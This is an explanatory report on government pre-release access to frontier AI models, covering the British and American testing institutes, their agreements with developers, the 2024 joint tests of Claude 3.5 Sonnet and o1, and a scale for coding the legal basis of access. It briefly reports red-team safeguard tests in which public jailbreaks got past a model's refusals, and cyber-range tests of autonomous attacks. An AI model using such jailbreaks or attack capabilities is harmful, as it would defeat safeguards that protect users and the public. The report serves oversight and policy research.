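# Government access to frontier AI models before release, and how to code it in AI scenarios

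## What pre-deployment access is and why it belongs among the measures of government capacity

Pre-deployment access is a government body's ability to examine an artificial intelligence (AI) model before its developer releases it to outside users. Since 2023 the British and American governments have tested some of the most capable models before release, mostly under voluntary agreements. Anyone who writes scenarios about the future of AI has to decide how much of this access a government has. That is hard to judge from the public record, because commentary often treats a signed agreement, a test result and a power to stop a release as the same thing.

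Governments want access to AI models before release because of the Collingridge dilemma. Officials know too little about a new technology's effects to govern it well, but by the time those effects are clear, companies and users depend on the technology and changing course is much harder. The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* presented the new state testing bodies in Britain, the United States and Singapore as an answer to that dilemma. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gave two further reasons: outsiders cannot verify the tests that developers run on their own models, and some tests need secret knowledge about weapons and attacks that only a government holds.

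### From the end of training to release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability of its time. A general-purpose model can perform a wide variety of tasks (UKAuthority, *UK Government launches AI Safety Institute*). As AI capabilities improve, a model can qualify as frontier one year and fall well short two years later.

Regulators who needed a fixed threshold have often based it on computing power. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, described 10<sup>26</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) as the emerging standard for extra scrutiny. He explained that governments settled for this rough proxy because people often discover what a model can do only after training, or even after release. Pre-deployment access lets governments measure the capability itself, though only once a model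 exists.

Training adjusts the model's weights, a very large file of numbers, over weeks or months. Along the way the developer saves checkpoints, which are versions of the model at particular points in its training and may differ from the version released. Before releasing the model, the developer trains it further to follow instructions and refuse certain requests, builds filters that block dangerous questions or answers, and sets up monitoring to catch misuse. The refusal training, filters and monitoring are the model's safeguards. Meanwhile, the developer's own staff test the model and decide on a release date.

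A government with access during this interval gets a particular checkpoint with particular safeguards, which may differ from what the public gets. OpenAI pointed to such a difference in December 2026, after the British institute published alarming results for the company's GPT-6.2 Astra model. The company said that the institute had tested a pre-release version and that the public version had stricter safeguards against high-risk cyber requests, according to the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte aştı*.

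Access can be "pre-deployment" in the usual sense and still begin long after a company has started using the model itself. In November 2026 the British institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), wrote a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. According to the business magazine Inc. Russia, they warned that companies increasingly use their strongest models in-house for months before the public sees them, that some of those models may never reach the market, and that governments therefore risk learning late what the technology can do.

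### What a government evaluation consists of

An evaluation is a structured assessment of a model's safety-relevant properties. The British founding paper of 2023 listed four areas: capabilities that could help people do harm, effects on society, the strength of the system's safeguards and security, and the risk that humans lose control of it. Evaluators use four main methods to assess these areas.

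The cheapest way to test a model is to ask it questions. Staff give it hundreds of written problems, in virology or chemistry for instance, and score the answers against a key or have experts grade them. This is a quick measure of knowledge, but a model that can describe a procedure may be no help to somebody trying to carry it out.

Agent tasks come closer to that. Evaluators give the model a goal and tools, such as a command line, and let it work through many steps alone. The British institute's cyber ranges, simulated computer networks for a model to attack, are of this type. Its hardest range in late 2026, Zero Energy, had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke through in every completed run, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol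 in none. GPT-6.2 Astra needed 5 hours and 18 minutes and about $50 in usage fees, according to TRT Haber. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed for the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, pointed out that an agent can reach the right final result after making a serious mistake, so evaluators have to read the whole sequence of steps to score these tasks.

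Expert red-teaming is less scripted. Specialists in fields such as biological weapons or computer intrusion spend hours or days trying to get dangerous help from the model in any way they can think of. They can find problems that nobody thought to write a test for, but the exercise is hard to repeat in the same form on the next model.

Tests of safeguards measure how hard it is to get past a model's refusals and filters. According to the British founding paper, they range from attacks on a complete system to close study of a single component. These tests need the safeguards on, but tests of raw capability work best with them off, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered. Developers frequently supply models with reduced or removed safeguards for this purpose, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a release from NIST,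 the American standards agency.

Results from such tests have limits, which the testers usually state. The models that beat Zero Energy ran without their cyber safeguards on a network that only approximates a real company's. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's technical authority on the subject, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation or that it could evade a capable security team. The British institute has never claimed to certify models. In its founding paper, it ruled out declaring any system "safe" and disclaimed responsibility for release decisions.

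### The two institutes

Rishi Sunak's government launched the AI Safety Institute on 2 November 2023, making its Frontier AI Taskforce permanent, according to the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*. On 14 February 2025, under a Labour government, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said its work would not change, but the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech and would have a new team on criminal misuse. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI) is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, not a regulator. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, note that it has no legal power to make companies share models and relies on their goodwill.

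The US AI Safety Institute (US AISI) followed from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. It was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement agency inside the Department of Commerce, and made agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 (NIST, *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*). On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), kept it within NIST, and directed its evaluations toward "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons (US Department of Commerce, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, 2025).

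The office got its third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), in the autumn of 2026, after President Trump signed the order described in Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*. The task list on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page nearly repeats the 2025 wording, with "SI" in place of "AI". The office's place in government is less settled. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior staff would move to the White House, and in November two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

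### Receiving, testing, learning and acting

A government receives a model when its staff can use it, over the internet or on their own machines. It tests the model when it also has the people, software, computing power and time to run evaluations. It learns something when the results are sound, arrive in time and reach a decision-maker. It can act when that decision-maker can change what happens next, whether by delaying the release, requiring another safeguard or getting possible victims to protect themselves.

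A government can have access to a model before release without having the power to delay it, as a hypothetical case shows. A country has a testing institute of forty people and a memorandum of understanding with a large foreign developer. Such a memorandum is a written agreement that states intentions and normally creates no enforceable duty. On 1 March, two weeks before the planned release, the developer gives the institute access to a checkpoint of its next model. Connecting the test software takes three days. The biology tests reveal little because the checkpoint still has its refusal training and refuses to answer most of the questions. In the cyber tests, on 11 March, the model breaks into a simulated water company without help, which no earlier model has managed. Two days later the minister receives a four-page summary and wants the release delayed by a month. But the memorandum only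 allows the institute to comment, and no statute gives the minister a say. The developer tightens one filter and releases the model on 15 March.

This government received the model, tested it and learned something important, but it had no power over the release. It can still usefully call the water companies and tell them what to fix. However, a coder who records only "access: yes" gives this country the same value as one whose minister could have kept the model off the market.

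Britain made something like that telephone call in December 2026. UK AISI's results went to the Prime Minister, and the NCSC used them to urge organisations to disconnect systems from the internet if they don't need it and to deal with vulnerabilities within hours. By then GPT-6.2 Astra had been on sale for two weeks.

The opposite mismatch occurred in the United States earlier in the year, when the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model in question days before it went offline, but the evaluations had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers. Transformer adds that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

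### Why access deserves its own variable

A scenario variable is a feature of an imagined future whose value can differ between versions of the story or change over time within one. Examples include the number of leading developers and the size of the largest training run. A capacity variable is a scenario variable that describes what a government can do, as opposed to what it wants or has announced. In September 2026, for example, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact. The Associated Press reported that by early November his administration had not said how it would monitor them. A coder can record the pact as policy, but it does not yet raise the value of a capacity variable.

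Access is a measure of government capacity and should be scored separately from general "oversight", partly because it can change within weeks. In May 2026, a single announcement raised the number of developers with CAISI agreements from two to five, as Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic. Later that month, according to Transformer, the Commerce Department removed the website section on the new agreements without explanation. A scenario that updates its government variables once a year would miss such changes.

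Access also differs by developer. For nearly two years the American institute had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic but had announced none with xAI, so any single national value for that period would have been wrong for at least one developer.

Access needs its own variable because it doesn't always track how well a government gets on with a company. Different parts of a government can be on different terms with the same company, as happened with Anthropic. The Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk in March 2026, and two lawsuits were still open in May, when CAISI announced that Anthropic had renegotiated its testing agreement, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

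Budgets are also a poor guide. The Associated Press puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Transformer counts $15 million, because it adds half of a two-year loan, and makes the British figure almost six times as large. These figures give some idea of how much testing each body can afford, but not of which models it received or when. A developer could withdraw access without changing either budget.

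The statute book is no better, since the agreements rest on consent. Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that UK AISI's access has been under threat, and no change in British law would have registered it. Even the written terms may be out of reach: the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 and had not published it the following month, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. A coder therefore has to piece the value together from announcements, developers' own documents, test reports and journalism, developer by developer, with five questions in hand:

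- What obliges or induces the developer to give access? This is the legal basis, and the answer may be goodwill, a written agreement, government pressure or an enforceable power.
- How much can the government examine? Depth runs from documents only to the model's weights, and it matters a good deal whether the safeguards come off for testing.
- When does access start, and how many days remain before release? Timing decides whether a finding can still affect the version that the public gets.
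- Who can end the arrangement, with how much notice and at what cost? That is its revocability; in the scores a higher number means that access is harder to end.
- Does the access yield any capacity to act? A government can score well on the other four questions and still, like the minister in the invented case, have nothing to do with its knowledge except pass it on.

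## Establishing the record: the 2024 agreements, the joint tests and the agreements that followed

Before a coder can answer any of those questions, someone has to work out which models a government received. The documents cover three things: a company's promise to give access, an agreement on how access will work, and a test of a named model. Only a test proves that access happened. It helps to keep one row for each model, with separate columns for promises and agreements, because a company can give a government one model before release and withhold the next.

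### The Bletchley pledge

AI companies promised Britain access to their models before it had a testing institute. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak told London Tech Week that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google's DeepMind would offer British researchers early access to new foundation models (large general-purpose models that other products build on), according to the New Statesman's *Rishi Sunak touts UK AI safety research at London Tech Week* (2023). In November he hosted governments and companies at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, and on the 2nd the summit's British chair issued a statement on testing.

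The full text, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), is more cautiously worded than most accounts of it suggest. It lists ten countries, the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. These participants "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models, both before and after deployment. The text names no model or date, and does not specify how long a government would have for testing or what a company would hand over. The governments' role in external evaluation mainly concerned models "developed within their countries", which for OpenAI and Anthropic meant the United States.

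Other British documents about the same session used stronger words. In the chair's summary of the whole summit, the UK government (2023) wrote that countries and companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next models before release. Sunak called the agreement a "landmark" in his closing remarks (UK government, *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, 2023), and the UK government press release announced a "ground-breaking plan". Ministers then told the UK Parliament that companies had agreed to "support" independent testing of their next models, and that Britain welcomed commitments to let the new institute test before deployment. Axios described the agreement as a commitment by "global leaders" in the headline of *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023).

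Accounts of who made the pledge differ too. *UK AI Summit Debrief Part 2*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, counted seven AI labs that had committed to testing by the British institute. *Safety first?*, from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, named only Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic, and dated their commitment to before the summit. The two papers may refer to different commitments. The session statement is the best source for coding because it is the most specific text and the one that names the participants. It supports an entry such as "statement of intent, ten companies, November 2023", but no entry in the access column.

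### What Britain received in the first half of 2024

Three months after Bletchley, the companies and the institute had still not settled how testing would work. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found faults. China Daily, relaying the story, cited unnamed sources close to the companies who said the companies had no legal obligation to change or delay a product because of the tests. The government replied that it would share findings with developers "as appropriate" and would expect them to act on any risks before launch, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*. Google DeepMind confirmed that it was working with the institute, while OpenAI and Meta declined to comment.

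Politico later reported, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's summary, that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share models with the institute before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind, which is based in London, had done so. Anthropic had released Claude 3, which the newsletter considered the most powerful publicly available model at the time, without giving the institute any time to test it. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told Politico, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

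UK AISI gave a more positive account ahead of the Seoul summit in May, writing of "real engagement" by the leading companies on pre-deployment testing and promising to share more in due course. The two accounts don't strictly contradict each other, because engagement could mean negotiations or work on models that nobody was yet free to discuss. For Claude 3, the evidence of no access is fairly good, because reporters asked Anthropic about it and its co-founder gave a reason why such testing was difficult. For a company that said nothing, "no access reported" is a better entry than "no access".

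The first well-documented British test of an American model before release came in June 2024, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic announced that it had shared the model with UK AISI for pre-deployment testing. In the passage that MeriTalk quoted, the company added that UK AISI had completed its tests and passed the results to US AISI under a memorandum between the two institutes. US AISI therefore received results on an Anthropic model two months before it announced any agreement with the company. A coder should give the two governments different entries, because Britain had access to the model while the United States received Britain's results.

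The kind of access Britain had is much less clear. Anthropic's model card, the document in which a developer describes a model and its testing, mentioned a "near-final model". Stein-Perlman (2024), in *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, argued on the day of release that UK AISI had probably received only "maximally shallow access". He reasoned that Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper, and noted that the card described techniques for getting answers without refusals as internal. This is a sensible guess, but it depends on what Anthropic left out, so it belongs in a notes column, attributed to him.

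*UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* (Hersey, 2024) reports that by November 2024 British officials counted 16 models that the institute had tested in its first year, one of them from OpenAI. This total can't be used to calculate coverage, the share of frontier releases that a government examined before release, unless someone can list the 16 models and identify which were tested before release.

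### The American agreements of 29 August 2024

On 29 August 2024, US AISI announced separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic. NIST described each as a framework for the institute to receive "major new models" from the company "prior to and following their public release". The institute and the companies would also do joint research on evaluating capabilities and risks and on reducing those risks. US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI to give both companies feedback on possible safety improvements.

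OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged publicly that their agreements included pre-release testing. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed an agreement on "pre-release testing of our future models" and thought it important for this to happen "at a national level". Clark told MeriTalk that the collaboration would let the institute test Anthropic's models before wide deployment.

A NIST spokesperson refused to share the memoranda, citing "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing*. The coder therefore has only a summary by one of the parties, which supports only some conclusions.

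It is safe to record that two separate agreements existed from that date, that they covered the periods before and after release, and that they included research and feedback. The summary does not settle what counts as a "major" model or who decides. A company might consider a cheaper version of its flagship too minor to share, or a large upgrade too small to need a new test. The announcement also left out:

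- how many days before release the institute would get a model;
- which checkpoint it would get, and with which safeguards;
- whether staff would work through an ordinary online interface or see anything deeper;
- whether the institute could publish results over a company's objection;
- how either side could end the arrangement.

The two memoranda may differ on any of these points, so filling a gap in the Anthropic record with something known about OpenAI would be a mistake.

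Later conduct fills some of the gaps. If the institute tests a model before release, the developer evidently gave access to that model, but the memorandum may not have required it, since a company can give more than it promised. If no test is made public, the company may have broken its word, the model may have fallen outside the agreement, or the institute may have tested it without disclosing the test. Formal access (what the documents grant) and actual access (what the government received for a given model) therefore need separate columns, and for 2024 most of the formal column has to read "unknown".

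### The two joint tests

Most of what the public knows about how access worked in that period comes from two joint reports by the institutes. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published the first, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 19 November, four weeks after the model's release. They published the second, on OpenAI's o1, on 18 December, 13 days after release (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The institutes had given each developer their initial findings before the model was released.

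In the "joint" testing, the institutes ran "separate but complementary tests", as MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) pointed out, and then discussed methods and findings with each other. The table gives each model's score, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | OpenAI o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Release date | 22 October 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
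| Domains | Biology, cyber, software and AI development, safeguards | Biology, cyber, software and AI development |
| Comparison models | Earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1-preview, GPT-4o | o1-preview, GPT-4o, both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Version tested | A pre-deployment version | An early version without all the planned safeguards |
| Length of access | "Limited period" | "Limited period" |
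| US cyber tasks (40) | 32.5% (35%) | 45% (35%) |
| UK cyber tasks, technical non-expert level | 90% (82%) | 79% (90%) |
| UK cyber tasks, apprentice level | 36% (29%) | 36% (46%) |
| US machine-learning engineering | 57% (48%) | 48% (49%) |
| UK software engineering | 66% (64%) | 50% (67%) |
| UK general reasoning | 47% (35%) | 57% (58%) |

The scores are out of date, and the British institute has since moved to much harder tests such as Zero Energy. The reports are still useful to a coder because they show what a government could do with a few weeks or days of access and what it chose to publish.

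#### How the institutes tested

Most of the tests were agent tasks. The model proposed one command at a time, and the evaluators' software ran it on an isolated machine and returned the result, until the model finished or ran out of steps. Staff spent some of the "limited period" preparing for the main run. They tried their tests on a separate set of practice tasks, checked the results for faults that might limit the model's performance, and adjusted the prompts and the environment.

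The cyber tasks were mostly puzzles in which the model had to find a hidden string of text in a vulnerable system. A model passed a task if it succeeded in at least one of ten attempts. US AISI used 40 public puzzles from hacking competitions, while UK AISI used 15 public ones and 32 written by its own and outside experts, partly to keep the answers out of models' training data. "Apprentice" level meant the skills of someone with one to three years in the profession. When testing Claude, UK AISI also gave hints or corrected the model's steps on some tasks it had failed, to find out how little human help it needed.

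In the machine-learning tests, a score of 0% meant the agent had not improved the model it was given, and 100% meant it had matched the best human result. UK AISI reported how often a single attempt succeeded on its mixed set of software and reasoning tasks.

US AISI tested biology with five sets of multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory work. The upgraded Claude did worse than human experts on cloning, laboratory protocols and scientific figures, about as well on tables, and slightly better on DNA and protein sequences when it could run its own code. OpenAI's o1 did worse than the experts on everything except tables. When US AISI rewrote some of the sequence questions so that o1 had to supply its own answers, its scores generally fell, which suggests that part of a multiple-choice score comes from ruling out wrong options. UK AISI ran biological tests on both models but published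 nothing from them, so a government may have known more than its published reports show.

The safeguard tests covered only Claude. Both institutes tried jailbreaks, inputs that trick a model into answering requests it should refuse. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that the publicly available jailbreaks that US AISI used got past the safeguards in most cases, and that UK AISI could routinely get past them. These findings apply to the version of the safeguards the institutes tested, and earlier research had found similar weaknesses in other companies' systems.

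US AISI also had help from other agencies in testing o1. According to NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the cyber tests, and specialists from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. The cyber specialists read transcripts of the model's attempts and commented on how realistic the tasks were. So by December 2024, officials outside US AISI were also gaining knowledge through the agreements.

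#### What limited the results

The version of o1 that the institutes tested made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its output, so staff changed their prompts, added simple ways for the agent to recover from errors, and reran all the tests. The institutes warned that a version better suited to using tools might have scored higher on many tests. UK AISI added that it did not have time to assess the upper limit of o1's capabilities.

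This affects how much a low score should reassure anyone. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) relays an argument by Righetti that a model that fails a test for a dangerous capability is probably safe in that respect, while one that passes is not necessarily dangerous. The first half of the argument requires a test that shows the most the model can do. The o1 test may not have done that, because it used an early checkpoint with faulty tool use and lasted an unknown number of days, and neither institute claimed that it had. In both reports, the institutes warn against reading the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. They also note that they spent much less on each task than a human would have cost, so the results may understate what the models could do.

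Some of the gaps between models are small. On the apprentice-level tasks, Claude scored 36% and the best comparison model 29%, a difference of one task out of 14. In machine-learning engineering, Claude scored several points higher than the earlier Claude, but US AISI found no statistically significant improvement. A coder who wrote "the government found a more capable cyber model" based on such a gap would overstate the finding.

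The reports also contain errors. The introduction to the Claude report gives the model's release date as 22 October, but a later page gives it as 10 October. That twelve-day difference would matter a good deal in a code for timing. In the o1 report, the list of main findings gives o1's success rate on the apprentice-level tasks as 46%, equal to that of the best comparison model. The detailed results and NIST's online summary give it as 36%, ten points behind that model.

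Comparing results across the two reports is also risky because both the task set and the model version changed. The upgraded Claude solved 36% of apprentice-level tasks in the November report and 46% in the December one. But the number of tasks at that level fell from 14 to 13, and the institutes tested a pre-release version in November and the released version in December. Either change could account for some of the difference, so it would be wrong to conclude that the model had improved by ten points in a month.

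The row for o1 would contain roughly the following. Both institutes had access before 5 December 2024, but the start date and number of days are unknown. They tested an early version with incomplete safeguards and gave OpenAI their initial findings before release. After release, they published their results, except those from the British institute's biology tests. That makes four or five solid facts, more than the public has for most models released since.

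### From two developers to five

On 5 May 2026 CAISI, as the American institute was by then called, announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST said these built on the earlier partnerships, which the government had renegotiated to reflect the Commerce Secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. The announcement summarised the agreements but did not include their text or the date of the renegotiation. A careful coder would therefore start a new entry for OpenAI and Anthropic under the revised terms, with May 2026 as the latest possible starting date, because some of what NIST announced in 2024 may no longer hold.

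NIST put the number of completed evaluations at more than 40, including some of advanced models "that remain unreleased". The figure refers to "such evaluations", and the sentence before it covers evaluations before release, assessments after release and other research, so the total is not necessarily a count of pre-deployment tests. Axios also mentions CAISI's published evaluation of models from China's DeepSeek, a company with which CAISI had announced no agreement. NIST's statement establishes that CAISI had tested more than one model that the public could not yet use, but it doesn't identify those models, so it adds nothing to any particular row.

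The rest of the announcement describes some existing practices and some things the agreements only make possible. Developers were already frequently supplying models with reduced or removed safeguards, though NIST didn't name the developers or give a number. The agreements allow for classified testing, since they "support testing in classified environments". Evaluators from across government "may participate", and they regularly give feedback through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies. US AISI had already involved specialists from four other bodies in a similar way when it tested o1.

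Secondary accounts soon blurred these differences. Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) says that the models "will be tested in classified environments", although this was only a possibility. Developers were already providing models with reduced safeguards, but Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026) says only that they "may provide" them. A depth score would therefore be too high if based on Nextgov/FCW and too low if based on Digital Policy Alert.

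Nextgov/FCW also wrote that the agreements with the three new companies "were renegotiated", but the renegotiated agreements were the older ones. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reported this correctly. The headline of The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* said the government had access to models from five major labs. Five agreements existed, but they didn't show whether CAISI had received a particular model, such as xAI's latest. The agreements are also separate from Executive Order 14409, which has its own classified threshold for cyber capabilities.

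### Britain's published memoranda

The British government has been more open about some of its agreements. It published a memorandum of understanding with Anthropic in February 2025 and one with OpenAI in July 2025. Both are broad partnership documents that cover AI in public services and the economy as well as cooperation with UK AISI.

If a published agreement sets no number of days for testing, a coder can record that the parties made no such promise in it. For the American memoranda, the same field has to stay "unknown", because the promise may be in a text that only NIST and the company have read. With a published text, the coder can also distinguish what the parties "will" do from what they "intend to explore".

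Still, the published memorandum may not be the document that governs testing. UK AISI tested the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 and took part in both joint tests later that year, before either memorandum appeared. Its access must have had some other basis, perhaps an unpublished agreement or only goodwill. Publication makes British terms easier to code, but it is not evidence that Britain gets earlier or greater access to models than the United States.

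### Ranking the sources

When documents disagree about a test, the joint technical report should take precedence, because the people who used the model wrote it and it describes the version, the methods and the faults. Readers may wrongly treat a score as a verdict on the model, which both institutes expressly ruled out. A less obvious mistake is to assume that the tested and released versions were the same. The o1 report describes the model in one place as a version released on 5 December and in another as an early version that lacked some of the safeguards planned for release. The more detailed description, which includes an account of the faults, is the better guide. Figures should come from the detailed results, since the summary may contain errors.

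The next source is the developer's system card or model card, which is often the earliest evidence that a test took place. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) disclosed that the two institutes had evaluated "a version of the o1 model" but left out their results, which appeared 13 days later. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* likewise mentioned the joint test of the upgraded Claude. The developer, which gave the access, also decides what the card includes, and the usual error is to read too much into an omission. A card without results doesn't mean that the results were bad, and a card that doesn't mention a government test is only weak evidence that there was none.

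Official releases rank third as evidence of what happened in a test, but they are the best evidence that an agreement exists, who made it and when. Coders misuse them by recording an agreement as access, or by using a total such as "more than 40" for something it doesn't measure. When a government issues several versions of the same news, as Britain did after Bletchley, the text that lists the participants and what they agreed to should override the speech and the press release. Releases can also change or disappear after publication. NIST's page on the 2024 agreements has a note that it was updated in February 2025, and the Commerce Department removed a website section on the 2026 agreements within weeks. Coders should therefore save a dated copy of each page.

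Press accounts rank last as a source for wording, because reporters and headline writers tend to strengthen verbs. On the day NIST announced a framework for receiving models, Nextgov/FCW reported that the institute had already "obtained access" to them. Repeated reports can also be mistaken for independent sources. China Daily, MSPoweruser and Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* all carried the companies' complaints of February 2024, but they all drew on the Financial Times, so they count as one source.

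The press is nevertheless the main source on failures, which neither governments nor companies have much reason to announce. Without reporters, the public would not have learned in 2024 that NIST was withholding the memoranda or that Anthropic had released Claude 3 without a British test. A press report should go into the record as "reported", with its date and the name of the outlet that first reported the story, and keep that label until a document or a statement from one of the parties confirms or contradicts it.

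## Coding the legal basis: voluntary, under pressure or compelled

A scenario writer needs to know why a developer gave the government access to its model, which a record of the test doesn't show. A company that gives access out of goodwill can stop when a new chief executive takes over, while a company under a legal duty risks a fine if it stops.

The American case became much harder to code in June 2026. In less than four weeks, President Trump signed an order that called for voluntary access, his Commerce Secretary restricted two Anthropic models under export law, and OpenAI limited the release of its newest model at the government's request.

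### Five levels and a yes/no code

The scale below runs from 0 to 4. Each entry applies to one developer, one government and one date.

| Level | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0. None | No law in force requires access, and nobody has reported a promise, an agreement or a test | Meta and the United States, early June 2026 |
| 1. Informal favour | The developer has given access or publicly promised it, but neither side has disclosed a written agreement | Anthropic and Britain, June 2024 |
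| 2. Written agreement | At least one side confirms a written agreement, and no law penalises a breach | xAI and the United States, May 2026 |
| 3. Agreement under pressure | The level 2 test is met, and the government has imposed or threatened a specific cost on this developer over a release or over access | OpenAI and the United States, late June 2026 |
| 4. Enforceable power | A law in force lets a named authority demand access from this developer, with a stated penalty for refusal | Large developers on the European Union (EU) market, since August 2026 |

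A coder assigns the highest level whose test the evidence meets, or writes "unknown" if there is too little evidence to choose a level. This code covers only the legal basis, and actual access is recorded in a separate column.

The hardest distinction is between an agreement and an agreement under pressure, because governments are always urging companies to do things. To code pressure, the coder needs a dated event in which the government made a company worse off or told it that it would. Urging alone doesn't count, and neither does a speech about possible regulation. Engadget's *OpenAI launches a limited preview of GPT-5.6* relays a New York Times report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft were giving the American government early access before Trump signed his June order, and that officials were urging Meta, the only holdout, to join them. Nobody reported that Meta suffered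 for staying out, so the urging doesn't change its code.

The pressure event that puts a developer at level 3 should involve that developer. Officials who punish one company also frighten its competitors, and if that counted, a single letter would move the whole industry to level 3 and the code would no longer distinguish between developers. Coders can record pressure on a competitor in the notes. They can do the same for a company that is under pressure but has no written agreement, which stays at level 1. Pressure also fades over time, so a change of government is a sensible time to check whether an old threat still has any effect.

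The yes/no code records whether an authority could use an enforceable power on a model that the developer has not yet released. It covers what the government could insist on if the developer refused. Without such a power, the answer is always "no", even when a government tests every model weeks before launch.

### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Its section on frontier models places duties on officials but not on developers (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and others had 60 days to finish two tasks.

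One was a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and setting a threshold. A model above the threshold is a "covered frontier model", and the director of the NSA decides which models qualify. Only cyber capabilities count, so the definition would exclude a model that was dangerous only because of its knowledge of biological viruses. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out that developers may not know in advance whether a model meets the classified criteria.

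The other was a voluntary framework "through which developers would be able to" ask whether a model under development is covered, give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Trusted partners are organisations that get a covered model early so that they can improve the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The order sets no criteria for choosing them and no penalty for a developer that ignores the framework.

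Companies quote section 3(c) for reassurance. Under it, nothing in section 3 "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. But this rule only governs how section 3 is read, and section 5 expressly preserves any authority agencies already have by statute. An official who wanted to stop a release could not rely on section 3 but could look for authority elsewhere, as the Commerce Department did within ten days.

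The order alone therefore doesn't change any developer's code. It is an instruction to design an offer, and a developer reaches level 2 only when it accepts such an offer in writing or already has its own agreement, as five developers did with CAISI.

### The block on foreign nationals

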